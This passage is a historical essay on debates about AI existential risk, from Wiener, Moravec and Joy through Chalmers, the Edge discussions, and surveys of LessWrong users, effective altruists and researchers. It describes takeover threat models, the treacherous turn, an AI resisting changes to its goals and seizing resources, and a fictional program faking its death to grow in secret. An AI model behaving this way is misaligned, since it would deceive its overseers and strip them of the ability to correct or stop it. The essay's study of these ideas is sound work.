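In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published an article saying that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He had asked AI researchers when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni considered too far away to foresee. He also criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys of researchers, including one Bostrom had conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller.

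Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's survey had not asked whether AI was dangerous. Russell had taken part and chosen "more than 25 years", yet he was one of the best-known researchers worried about AI. Much of the harm from climate change is also decades away, and few people think that is a good reason to ignore it. The survey results could just as easily have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

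Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to trust an expert who says something is impossible, but people remember it because Rutherford was wrong, and it doesn't show how often such experts are right.

Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still insisted that scientists should judge the risk using data, which is reasonable, but his own data did not measure that risk.

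Dafoe and Russell described the problem using fewer assumptions than Bostrom did. They said the danger came from using a process more intelligent than the people who had set its objectives, when the results might be unpredictable and irreversible. Their argument does not require a takeoff that lasts days or an AI that conquers the world alone.

### What language models have changed

Bostrom wrote before the rise of large language models. Their success supports his guess that programmed AI would arrive before copied brains, and his prediction that people would put more effort into AI once it looked promising. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, and they think the success of ChatGPT is the simplest explanation. The feedback in the takeoff formula has also become more plausible, because AI is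 software and language models can write software, though this doesn't settle how quickly recalcitrance rises.

The overhang argument now looks weaker. Bostrom imagined a machine that reached human level and then read everything people had written. Language models read much of it while still far below human level at most tasks, and their developers were already buying huge amounts of computing power by then. The participants in Grace's discussion had expected models to read this early. Several companies now have models of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a single project getting far ahead of the others. But a lead of a few months could still be decisive if progress became fast enough.

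Language models have also weakened the claim that a simple, meaningless goal is the easiest kind to give a machine. They can discuss human values in detail, and nobody had to write those values as a formula. The orthogonality thesis is unaffected, because a system that can explain why murder is wrong need not care about preventing it. Developers now have to find out whether training has given a model the goals they intended, and they can't rule out the treacherous turn even after years of helpful conversations.

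In 2024 Quillette argued that Bostrom had mistaken code for something with desires, and described ChatGPT as a "zombie librarian" that posed no existential risk. Developers have since used language models to build agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the librarian is no longer a good comparison. Quillette also conceded that Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to feel anything. A chess program, for example, has no desire to win but still chooses moves that defeat its opponent.

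Swoboda and colleagues set out the case for concern in 2025 using much the same steps as Bostrom. They also described the danger of people using AI to help make biological or chemical weapons, which doesn't depend on any of those steps.

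## What earlier popular writers said about AI, and why most said little

Before Bostrom, several well-known scientists and engineers had warned general readers about intelligent machines, from 1960 onward, but they accepted only part of the argument, gave it little space, or thought the outcome acceptable. The most famous writers on the mind mostly said little about the subject until 2014 and 2015, when a literary agent asked them about it and published their answers.

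### Warnings before 2009

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came closest to the later argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from earlier games. After ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it, and Wiener concluded that its maker no longer had complete control over it.

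He thought speed made such machines dangerous. People can in principle work out what a machine is doing, but they may finish long after the machine has. He imagined a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also considered a machine that decides when to launch missiles. Nobody could train it on real wars, because the wars needed to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to use war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

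Wiener therefore accepted the premises about goals and irreversible mistakes more than forty years before Bostrom's paperclip example. He was more cautious about machines' abilities, and expected the human brain to stay ahead of them at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least". He worried about how fast machines work, not how fast they might redesign themselves. Good had outlined the intelligence explosion a year earlier, so both halves of the case were in print by 1960, but in different places and mainly for scientists. A LessWrong user who later posted extracts in *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* was struck by how much they overlapped with the site's discussions.

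Novelists reached a much larger public. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists several whose plots anticipated parts of the later argument about AI risk. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads through computer networks, learns to protect itself and acquire resources, and fakes its own death so it can grow in secret. *AI Risk & Opportunity* also lists a non-fiction writer, Cade, who argued in 1966 that countries would have to hand over decisions to intelligent machines or be dominated by countries that already had.

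Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, went further than any of them by writing in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threaten human existence and that people should build them anyway. He saw very little choice, because a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy a less capable civilisation. In a later book, *Robot*, he compared people to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the continent to North America, slightly more efficient northern mammals displaced almost all of them within a few thousand years. Robot industries would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until human beings could not afford to live. Moravec thought that taxes on those industries might support people in comfort for a long time. He still expected robots to surpass and succeed us, and he accepted that the change could be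 permanent.

The same passage frightened Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long article for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his worry to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle were arguing about whether people would merge with robots. Searle said they couldn't, because robots couldn't be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, which contained the passage. It described people slowly coming to depend on machines until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy found the reasoning persuasive and then learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs and badly injured a friend of Joy's.

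Joy expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which he thought was enough for the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec described. But he grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and all three alarmed him because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a small group with the right knowledge could release a robot or microbe that could then multiply. Joy accepted that machines might surpass people and that a mistake could spread beyond anyone's control. He put less weight on the possibility that a machine might cause a disaster by doing exactly what its makers had asked.

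Joy wanted people to give up research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and that society should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Five years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, he forecast human-level AI by about 2030. He was as confident as any popular writer in the first two premises, that machines would surpass people and that change would be fast. The third premise, about goals, mattered much less to him because he expected people to become part machine. He knew about the darker possibilities, though, because he had printed Kaczynski's passage.

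Two other authors gave AI a small place in books about catastrophe. The British cosmologist Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Hour* (2003) that civilisation had only about an even chance of surviving the century, and he worried most about biotechnology. Richard Posner, an American federal judge, asked in *Catastrophe* (2004) how law and cost-benefit analysis should deal with dangers such as asteroids and bioterrorism. Both took the possibility of very capable machines seriously, but they included it in a long list of dangers, much as Bostrom's 2002 paper had. Rees later became firmer about that possibility. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, he predicts "the end of organic thinking" in the 2015 collection *What to Think About Machines That Think*.

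### The philosophers of mind

Popular books about minds and machines sold well in these years, but most of the famous disputes were about whether a machine could think at all. Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, from 1980, was meant to show that a computer could handle language cleverly without understanding it. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer program could reproduce human thought. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) pointed out that none of this bears directly on the danger. He proposed to measure intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

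Douglas Hofstadter, who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and invited people who predicted such machines to debate the prospect. According to Chalmers, in a contribution published in 2005 Hofstadter was sceptical about predicting AI from trends in computer hardware and about forecasts measured in decades.

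Chalmers named only four academics who had written about the subject: Hofstadter, Moravec, Bostrom and Hanson. He found the neglect odd, because even a small chance of an intelligence explosion would matter enormously and the idea raised old philosophical questions about minds and values. Good had been an eminent academic, yet few people appreciated his 1965 article at the time. Later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at Singularity Institute workshops. Chalmers suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had perhaps put academics off, but he offered no evidence.

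The philosopher David Chalmers had been interested in these ideas since he was a student, and first heard the word "singularity" used in this sense in 1997. He began to work on them seriously only after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's public conference. Although he thought the question was important, he had published little on it for more than a decade, until the small community around Yudkowsky gave him an occasion to.

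Chalmers set out the argument so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises were that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after AI+, unless something such as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. These longer timescales made his conclusion much easier to defend than Yudkowsky's leap within weeks or hours, though they would also give people far more time to notice mistakes.

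He separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in cleverness. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

**2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years**

After four years the speed would in theory be infinite. Chalmers noted that physics rules this out, but he saw no reason to think human brains were anywhere near the physical limit.

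The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's paper and then gave two special issues to responses. Introducing the first, Awret listed Dennett, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, Hanson and Bostrom among its contributors, and said that Kurzweil and the historian of AI Pamela McCorduck would appear in the second. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers thanked his respondents for 26 contributions. Many academics were evidently willing to discuss the idea when a respected colleague published it in a journal and an editor asked them to respond.

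### Lanier and the Edge discussion of 2014

In November 2014, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and author, visited John Brockman, a literary agent who represented many popular science writers and ran Edge, a website where they debated one another. News reports about Musk and Hawking were bothering Lanier, so he came to Brockman and talked for an hour. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to what he called a religious story about computers, whose believers expect a threshold after which a superior being will run the world. He thought this belief did more damage than the machines.

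One of his examples was automatic translation. It depends on copying fresh examples from millions of human translators every day, without paying them, but companies present it as the work of an intelligent machine. He compared this to a religion in which people build pyramids for a god and the priests benefit.

Lanier addressed the danger to humanity with a thought experiment about cheap drones that can kill people. In one version, teenagers or terrorists send them out, and in the other an AI does. He argued that people die either way, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the program. The example works because he gave the AI no more skill than a gang of teenagers. Bostrom was concerned about a machine that could outplan everyone trying to take its drones away, and Lanier dismissed that as speculation.

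Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014) discussed Lanier's talk alongside an article by Searle from the previous month in *The New York Review of Books*. Searle, a sceptic in the 1980s, had returned to the subject because other people were suddenly talking about it.

Brockman invited comments on Lanier's piece, and the page lists eighteen respondents. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) answered some of them within days. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the worry rested only on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. MIRI replied that its case did not depend on this, and that several of its people expected human-level AI later than leading AI scientists did. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, could not see what a program would gain by making itself impossible to alter. MIRI answered with Bostrom's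 point that an AI has reason to keep its goals from being changed.

Not all the commentators were dismissive. McCorduck agreed with Bostrom that both the benefits and the perils were real, and noted that the main association of AI researchers had been holding panels on ethics for five years, since around the time of its Asilomar study. Kelly continued the argument on his blog, The Technium, where he wrote that training machines to behave well would force people to examine their own confused morality. He called this "an opportunity – not a horror".

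### What Dennett and Pinker answered

Brockman chose thinking machines as the subject of Edge's annual question for 2015. *What Do You Think About Machines That Think* drew 186 responses, totaling about 131,500 words. The introduction mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence, Rees's book and Hawking's warning, so anyone who read it would have seen the issue of existential risk raised.

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) wrote that the fear of AI had the marks of an urban legend: a little scientific plausibility and a deliciously frightening punchline. He added that "a few illustrious converts", among them Musk, Hawking and Chalmers, had made it hard to ignore. This may well explain why the story spreads, but it doesn't show that the story is false.

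Dennett feared a different disaster, that of "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". People use calculators because they are faster and satellite navigation because it works, and each choice makes sense. He expected that doctors who overruled a diagnostic system with a better record than theirs would soon face malpractice suits, and that people might end up depending on systems that understand nothing while losing the skills to manage without them. Kaczynski's passage had described a similar drift into dependence, but its machines were cleverer than people.

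The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the fuller rebuttal in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, because thought is a form of computation, but he gave several reasons not to worry. He argued that nobody would have a lasting economic motive to build such a machine, since a device that drives a car or predicts an epidemic does not need a complete human mind. Human-level AI, he wrote, was still "the standard 15-to-25 years away", and engineers would put safeguards into robots as they do into table saws. He thought people who feared a takeover were projecting the psychology of aggressive males onto intelligence, which he saw as only the ability to find means to an end.

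MIRI had answered the last point when Pinker made it in the 2014 discussion. It welcomed his view of goals as a version of the orthogonality thesis, but argued from instrumental convergence that even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reason to get more computers and prevent interference.

Pinker's argument about safeguards is harder to answer. He considered an AI so intent on one goal, such as gathering energy, that it ignored another, such as human safety. He thought this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions. He wrote that progress was in fact slow and that people would learn from each small step. His disagreement with Bostrom was partly about speed, as Hanson's had been. It was also about whether experience with weaker machines would reveal what a stronger one would do, which Bostrom's treacherous turn gives some reason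 to doubt. Pinker's economic forecast has done badly since, as companies have spent enormous sums on general-purpose systems.

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and bestselling critic of religion, shared Pinker's view of the mind but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse*, Harris (2015) argued that ordinary matter can produce general intelligence, since about 1,200 cubic centimetres of brain already does. He concluded that people will probably build something superhuman one day if they keep improving computers. He and Pinker disagreed about what people would choose to build, which their shared view of the mind couldn't settle.

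### Counting the answers

Computer scientists' answers are easier to compare. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* collected extracts from 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers, choosing passages about what AI might want and what might happen. The first nineteen essays in its alphabetical list, from Ross Anderson to Peter Norvig, divide roughly as follows:

| Position in the extract | Essays | Writers |
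|---|---|---|
| Losing control to machines, or being replaced by them, is a real possibility | 4 | Bach, Bongard, Dietterich, Hillis |
| The fear is mistaken or exaggerated | 8 | Brooks, Draves, Gershenfeld, Hassabis with Legg and Suleyman, Helbing, Kosko, Krause, Norvig |
| A nearer danger comes first | 2 | Anderson, Kleinberg with Mullainathan |
| No clear view on the risk | 5 | Christian, Gelernter, Hearst, Lloyd, Martin |

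Some of these placements are debatable. Dirk Helbing, for example, thought people might be unable to control intelligent machines, but that the machines would develop better ethics than ours. The four contributors with ties to MIRI all come later in the alphabet, so the complete list would include a somewhat larger share of worried contributors. A count of computer scientists is also weak evidence of what the novelists, artists and physicists who wrote much of the collection thought. Edge's press page includes a comment from June 2018 that the essays as a whole were equally pessimistic and optimistic.

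Even with those limits, the sceptics outnumbered the worried two to one, and several gave specific reasons. Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, complained that Good had fetishized intelligence. Norvig had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and doubted that a mind a thousand times faster would have done better. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that when people see a program label a photograph correctly, they wrongly assume it understands the picture as they would.

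Thomas Dietterich took the idea of an intelligence explosion more seriously and looked for a way to interrupt it. He thought a machine would have to run experiments, discover useful simplifications, use them to design better programs, and then give those programs the freedom and resources to repeat the process. He considered only the last step dangerous, and engineers already limit the resources of new systems every day. He called the idea that a devious machine could talk people out of such limits good science fiction. Both Good, in 1970, and Vinge, in 1993, had thought a machine would get around its limits by persuading people.

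Five of the extracts contain no view on the risk, even though MIRI had searched the essays for the passages most relevant to AI's motives and effects, and the question had referred to human extinction. Ursula Martin, for example, wrote about what sort of thinking machine might suit a salt marsh. Many earlier writers may also have said little about the risk because they had other things they wanted to say about computers.

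### Five explanations for the silence

These writers most often gave AI's past disappointments as their reason. Lanier described "AI winters", when researchers promise too much, investors lose patience and careers end. Dennett referred to decades of hype, and Pinker to a forecast that never got any closer to coming true. Supporters' own predictions had added to the doubt. Chalmers lists Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicting the singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete. The Technium adds that people define "real" AI as whatever machines can't yet do, so it always seems to be in the future.

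The belief that human-level AI was far off explains a lack of urgency better than a lack of interest. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, yet he wrote a long paper about it. Around 1960, expectations were high, and some of Wiener's friends expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but that optimism didn't produce a wave of popular books about the danger.

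The explanation that writers expected people to merge with machines fits a much smaller group. Kurzweil expected this, and so did Danny Hillis, who built supercomputers. Hillis had told Kurzweil that "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it". When Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask Hillis about the passages that had upset him, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. By 2015 Hillis sounded less relaxed, and wrote on Edge that thinking machines would seek power and that organisations always drift away from their designers' intentions. The explanation does not fit Dennett, who thought the machines too stupid to trust, or Pinker, who expected people to stay in control of them.

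The stigma of science fiction is harder to document, because few people admit that they avoided a subject out of embarrassment. Joy came close to admitting it. He had heard talk of intelligent robots but considered it science fiction until somebody he respected told him it was realistic. When he wondered why the killer robots on television had never worried him, he concluded that people accept new technology too easily and that those who build it get too absorbed to think about where it leads. Others used the association with science fiction as an argument against the concern. Pinker asked readers to put aside "sci-fi disaster plots", and Kai Krause, a software designer, said Hollywood should be ashamed. Chalmers's guess about academics and what Karnofsky heard in San Francisco about researchers afraid of looking unserious also suggest that the stigma kept people quiet, but both were describing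 other people.

Writers may have said little because they lacked a single work to argue with. Good's and Wiener's articles were available, but each covered only part of the case, and readers ignored one and apparently forgot the other. The replies to Chalmers show how much difference a careful academic paper could make. The Edge discussion is weaker evidence that *Superintelligence* had a similar effect, because Brockman mentioned the book but Lanier had come to talk about Musk and Hawking. A famous person's alarm probably gave many of these writers a stronger reason to respond than a better argument did.

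They may also have known the argument and thought it wrong. But MIRI suggested that the Edge critics probably hadn't had time to read Bostrom. Years later, in comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, admirers of Pinker's books were sad that he still seemed not to have heard of instrumental convergence. Ignorance is only a partial explanation, and a convenient one for people who hold the view he rejects. Pinker's 2015 essay leaves out instrumental convergence, but it describes a machine that commandeers energy at the expense of human safety and explains why he thinks engineers would prevent this.

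His opinion was not new. In *How the Mind Works* (1997) he had asked why anyone would need to order a robot not to do harm when they could avoid ordering it to do any. Searle had rejected Kurzweil's forecast in person in 1998, and Hofstadter had debated the subject in public by 2000. For these three, disagreement is a better explanation than ignorance. It is impossible to tell whether the same is true of the many writers who wrote nothing, since people seldom publish refutations of ideas they think too silly or remote to matter.

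Some of them later changed their views. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had helped readers find Slate Star Codex, wrote that he no longer put AI "too far behind" dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. He described his new position as tentative, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could usefully say about machines more intelligent than people. Hofstadter's change was more painful. In a 2023 interview he said that recent AI had made his deepest beliefs collapse, and that he now feared machines would soon leave humanity far behind. He had known the argument for more than twenty years, but had doubted the timing until he saw the recent advances.

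## What surveys of readers and AI researchers found

Brockman put his question about thinking machines to well-known people, while surveys reached people who had never published an opinion on the subject. When Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong users in 2014, about half of respondents had never written a comment on the site, and more than a third had no account.

### How people found LessWrong and what they feared

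Alexander first surveyed LessWrong users in 2009. That survey drew 166 responses, according to *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, a post that lists each year's turnout. The next survey, in 2011, drew 1,090, and Alexander then ran one every year through 2014. He asked people, among other things, how they had found the site and which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The table combines his *2011 Survey Results* with the results he published for the next three years.

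| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
| Came through HPMOR | 18.0% | 22.1% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Had followed since Overcoming Bias | 27.7% | 22.4% | 17.4% | 14.0% |
| Named unfriendly AI as likeliest catastrophe | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Named an engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| Named nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% |

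*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) brought in a growing share of users, but the share who named AI was almost the same in 2014 as in 2011. An engineered pandemic was the most common answer every year.

Some of these changes could be due to chance. A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary between random samples. For the change in HPMOR's share between 2011 and 2014, it is:

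**√(0.180 × 0.820 ÷ 1,090 + 0.256 × 0.744 ÷ 1,503) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points**

The share rose by 7.6 points, nearly five standard errors, which chance alone would almost never produce. The share naming AI fell by 0.3 points, about a fifth of a standard error, so there is no sign of a real change. The dip in 2012 is about two standard errors. It might be real, but comparing eight kinds of disaster over four years should produce a few gaps that large by chance.

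This calculation treats each survey as a new random sample of users, but people chose whether to take part. Someone who loved HPMOR may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire than someone who found the site through a search engine. The surveys also stayed open for different lengths of time, from 23 days in 2012 to 40 in 2013.

About half of the people who answered in 2014 had also taken an earlier survey. How each of them had first arrived had not changed, and many probably still feared the same disaster. The four results for AI therefore count some people's opinions several times, so their steadiness is less impressive than agreement among four polls of different people would be. If newcomers had been more worried than longstanding users, the repeat respondents' answers would have partly hidden the difference.

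HPMOR's share also rose partly because the proportion who had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias halved, which would have raised every other group's share even if HPMOR had recruited no faster than before. Among people who came later, HPMOR's share rose from about 25% in 2011 to 30% in 2014, with nearly all of the increase happening by 2013. That is still a rise of about two and a half standard errors, but it is much smaller than the overall rise.

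The story brought 400 of the 2013 respondents to the site, more than any other source. Slate Star Codex had sent only 20 people by then and 40 by 2014. The blog that sent the most people from 2011 to 2013 was Common Sense Atheism, which Muehlhauser wrote before he ran the institute.

More users had finished HPMOR than the Sequences. In 2014, 60% said they had read the story and another 15% had started it, while 28% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences and 7% had never heard of them. When Alexander pointed this out to a similar group in 2012, he introduced Yudkowsky as the man who wrote the Harry Potter story.

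These totals can't show whether HPMOR made its readers more afraid of AI. If the people who came through HPMOR were exactly as worried as everyone else, the share naming AI would stay the same no matter how many came. Measuring the story's effect would require comparing its readers with similar people who hadn't read it, preferably knowing what both groups thought beforehand.

Posting on LessWrong declined from about 2013, but the number of survey responses barely changed, with 1,506 after 23 days in 2013 and 1,503 after 27 days in 2014. Alexander saw no good evidence that the community was shrinking.

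### Why so few people named AI

In the discussion of the 2011 results, one user thought it looked bad for the Singularity Institute that fewer than 17% of respondents had named unfriendly AI, when nearly 39% had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences. Another replied that if 83% had named it, people would have taken that as evidence of groupthink.

The wording of the question explains some of the gap. Alexander asked which disaster was most likely, so someone who thought AI would be worse than a pandemic but less likely might have named a pandemic. He also asked only about the years before 2100. Someone who expected superintelligent machines in 2150 could consider them the greatest danger humanity would ever face and still name a pandemic.

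Many LessWrong users expected the singularity to be a long way off. Alexander asked them when it would happen, and told them to leave the answer blank if they didn't believe in it. The median date moved later during the years when concern about AI reached the public, from 2067 in 2009 to 2080 in 2011 and 2090 in 2014. A quarter of those who gave a date in 2014 chose 2150 or later.

People who were more involved in the community were more worried. In a comment on *2011 Survey Results*, a user analyzed 822 responses and measured involvement by combining karma, how much of the Sequences people had read, and how long they had been in the community. The most involved more often named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe, expected the singularity sooner, and gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding catastrophe before 2100.

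This result could have arisen because reading LessWrong persuaded people, or because people who already feared AI read more and stayed longer while others lost interest. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years, starting when they first arrived.

### A probability with the wrong label

Alexander also asked how likely a global catastrophe was, and the label on the answers seems to have caused a mistake. In 2011 he asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people, and the median answer was 80%. The 2012 results, labeled "No catastrophic risk", also had a median of 80%.

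In 2013 the label became "P(Global catastrophic risk)", probably because it lost the word "No" while the question stayed the same. The median of 80% that year and the next would then be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If it were the chance of a catastrophe, users' estimate would have jumped from 20% to 80% in a single year, which is hard to believe when the comments showed no sign of panic.

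In the 2014 survey, people who rated MIRI's mission highly tended to give a lower number, with a correlation of −0.17. Alexander found it strange that people who agreed with the ideas in the Sequences seemed to believe less in global catastrophic risk. But if the number was really the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, they believed in the risk more, as the closely involved users had in 2011.

In 2011 Alexander wrote that people who thought catastrophe likely were also more inclined to believe in global warming. On the corrected reading, the 2014 figures show a weak relationship in the opposite direction. This discrepancy leaves some doubt about the correction, although he may have made the same mistake in 2011. The relationship with support for MIRI is also weak on either reading, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in people's answers.

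### Sympathy for MIRI

In 2014 Alexander asked users to rate MIRI's mission and effectiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were 3.90 for mission and 3.23 for effectiveness. Users were therefore much more sympathetic to concern about AI than the 16% figure suggests, though they were less sure that the institute was doing much about it. Karnofsky had also judged the mission and effectiveness separately in 2012, and had been much harsher about the effectiveness.

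Sympathetic readers rarely donated. Of the 1,011 people who said how much they had given to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality, at least three-quarters had given nothing. The average was $512, so a few large donors must have provided most of the money. In 2013, users who called themselves effective altruists had given the two organisations an average of $800, compared with $53 for everyone else.

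For many LessWrong users, AI was probably just one of several subjects on the site. In 2012 Alexander invited people to describe LessWrong in 140 characters. One wrote that people interested in social skills and philosophy shared the site with AI theorists, and that the two groups didn't notice each other. Another called it a "robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter".

LessWrong users were also unlike the general public. In 2014 they were 87% male, their average age was under 28, and more than a third were students. Only 42 of the 1,503 respondents worked in AI, so the surveys provide almost no evidence of how the argument reached AI researchers.

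### Effective altruists in 2014

LessWrong may have had more influence through the people it sent to other movements. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues asked members how they had first heard of effective altruism. Of the 813 people who considered themselves members of the movement, 255 (31.4%) named LessWrong and 119 named friends, the next most common answer. More people also credited LessWrong than any other source with getting them more involved.

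The survey team advertised on LessWrong and in Facebook groups for effective altruists. They could not get GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, two of the movement's main organisations, to distribute the questionnaire. Hurford and colleagues admit that they may therefore have included too many LessWrong users and too few people from elsewhere. At least 288 members reached the questionnaire through a link on LessWrong. Two commenters on the analysis disagreed with the team that this was the best sampling method available.

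The true share from LessWrong was probably lower than 31%, but there are two reasons to think it was still large. When 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, surveyed its own members, LessWrong was the second most common way they had found the movement. The movement was also small, with between one and two thousand people by one estimate from the time, so even the 255 people in this sample would have been a substantial part of it.

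AI was already a common concern among them, though it was far from the main one. Members could choose as many causes as they liked:

| Cause | Members supporting it | Share of 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Risks from AI | 332 | 41% |
| The environment | 317 | 39% |
| Other existential risks | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |

Donating to a cause shows stronger support than endorsing it on a questionnaire. When members listed the charities they had given to in 2013, 211 named the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 named MIRI. MIRI had the fourth-largest number of donors, behind three charities that fought poverty and disease.

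The survey began in May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* was published, but the team accepted answers until early October, so some people may have read the book or read about it before they answered. The donations are better evidence of concern before the book, because people made them in 2013.

If LessWrong taught its users to worry about AI, the members who came through it should have been more worried than the others. Hurford and colleagues contradict themselves about this. In one place they write that people from LessWrong were more likely to support work on existential risk, which they call unsurprising, but in another they write that the difference was not statistically significant, which they call surprising.

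Their figures support the more cautious statement. Support for existential risk was 45.5% among those who came through the LessWrong link, 40.0% among those from the main Facebook group, and 33.9% among those the team had contacted personally. The gap between LessWrong and Facebook is only a little more than one standard error. The gap between LessWrong and the personal contacts is about two standard errors, but there were only 121 personal contacts, and the team had chosen them. Many people also used both LessWrong and the Facebook group, which would make those two groups more alike.

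### AI researchers before LessWrong

Decades earlier, in 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States, and one question asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that about half of those who answered it considered the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Many researchers who wrote nothing about the danger may therefore have known of it and even taken it seriously.

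By 2006, expectations were much lower at a conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said never and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. People with either view had little reason to make the risk a priority.

The first survey to put a number on the danger came from FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. The median estimates for some of them were:

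| Cause | A billion or more dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |

The median for human extinction from any cause was 19%.

For AI, the estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same. This suggests that participants thought an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone. They thought a pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but less than half as likely to end humanity. A similar view could help explain why LessWrong users kept choosing pandemics when Alexander asked them about a disaster that could leave hundreds of millions alive.

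Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised readers to take it with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, though some people may have left an answer blank to mean zero. They didn't report how many people had answered, and everyone who did had chosen to spend four days discussing catastrophes. Most importantly, the participants were not a sample of AI researchers. Their 5% estimate shows that by 2008 a circle of people interested in disasters considered AI about as dangerous as anything else on the list.

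### Kruel's letters to experts

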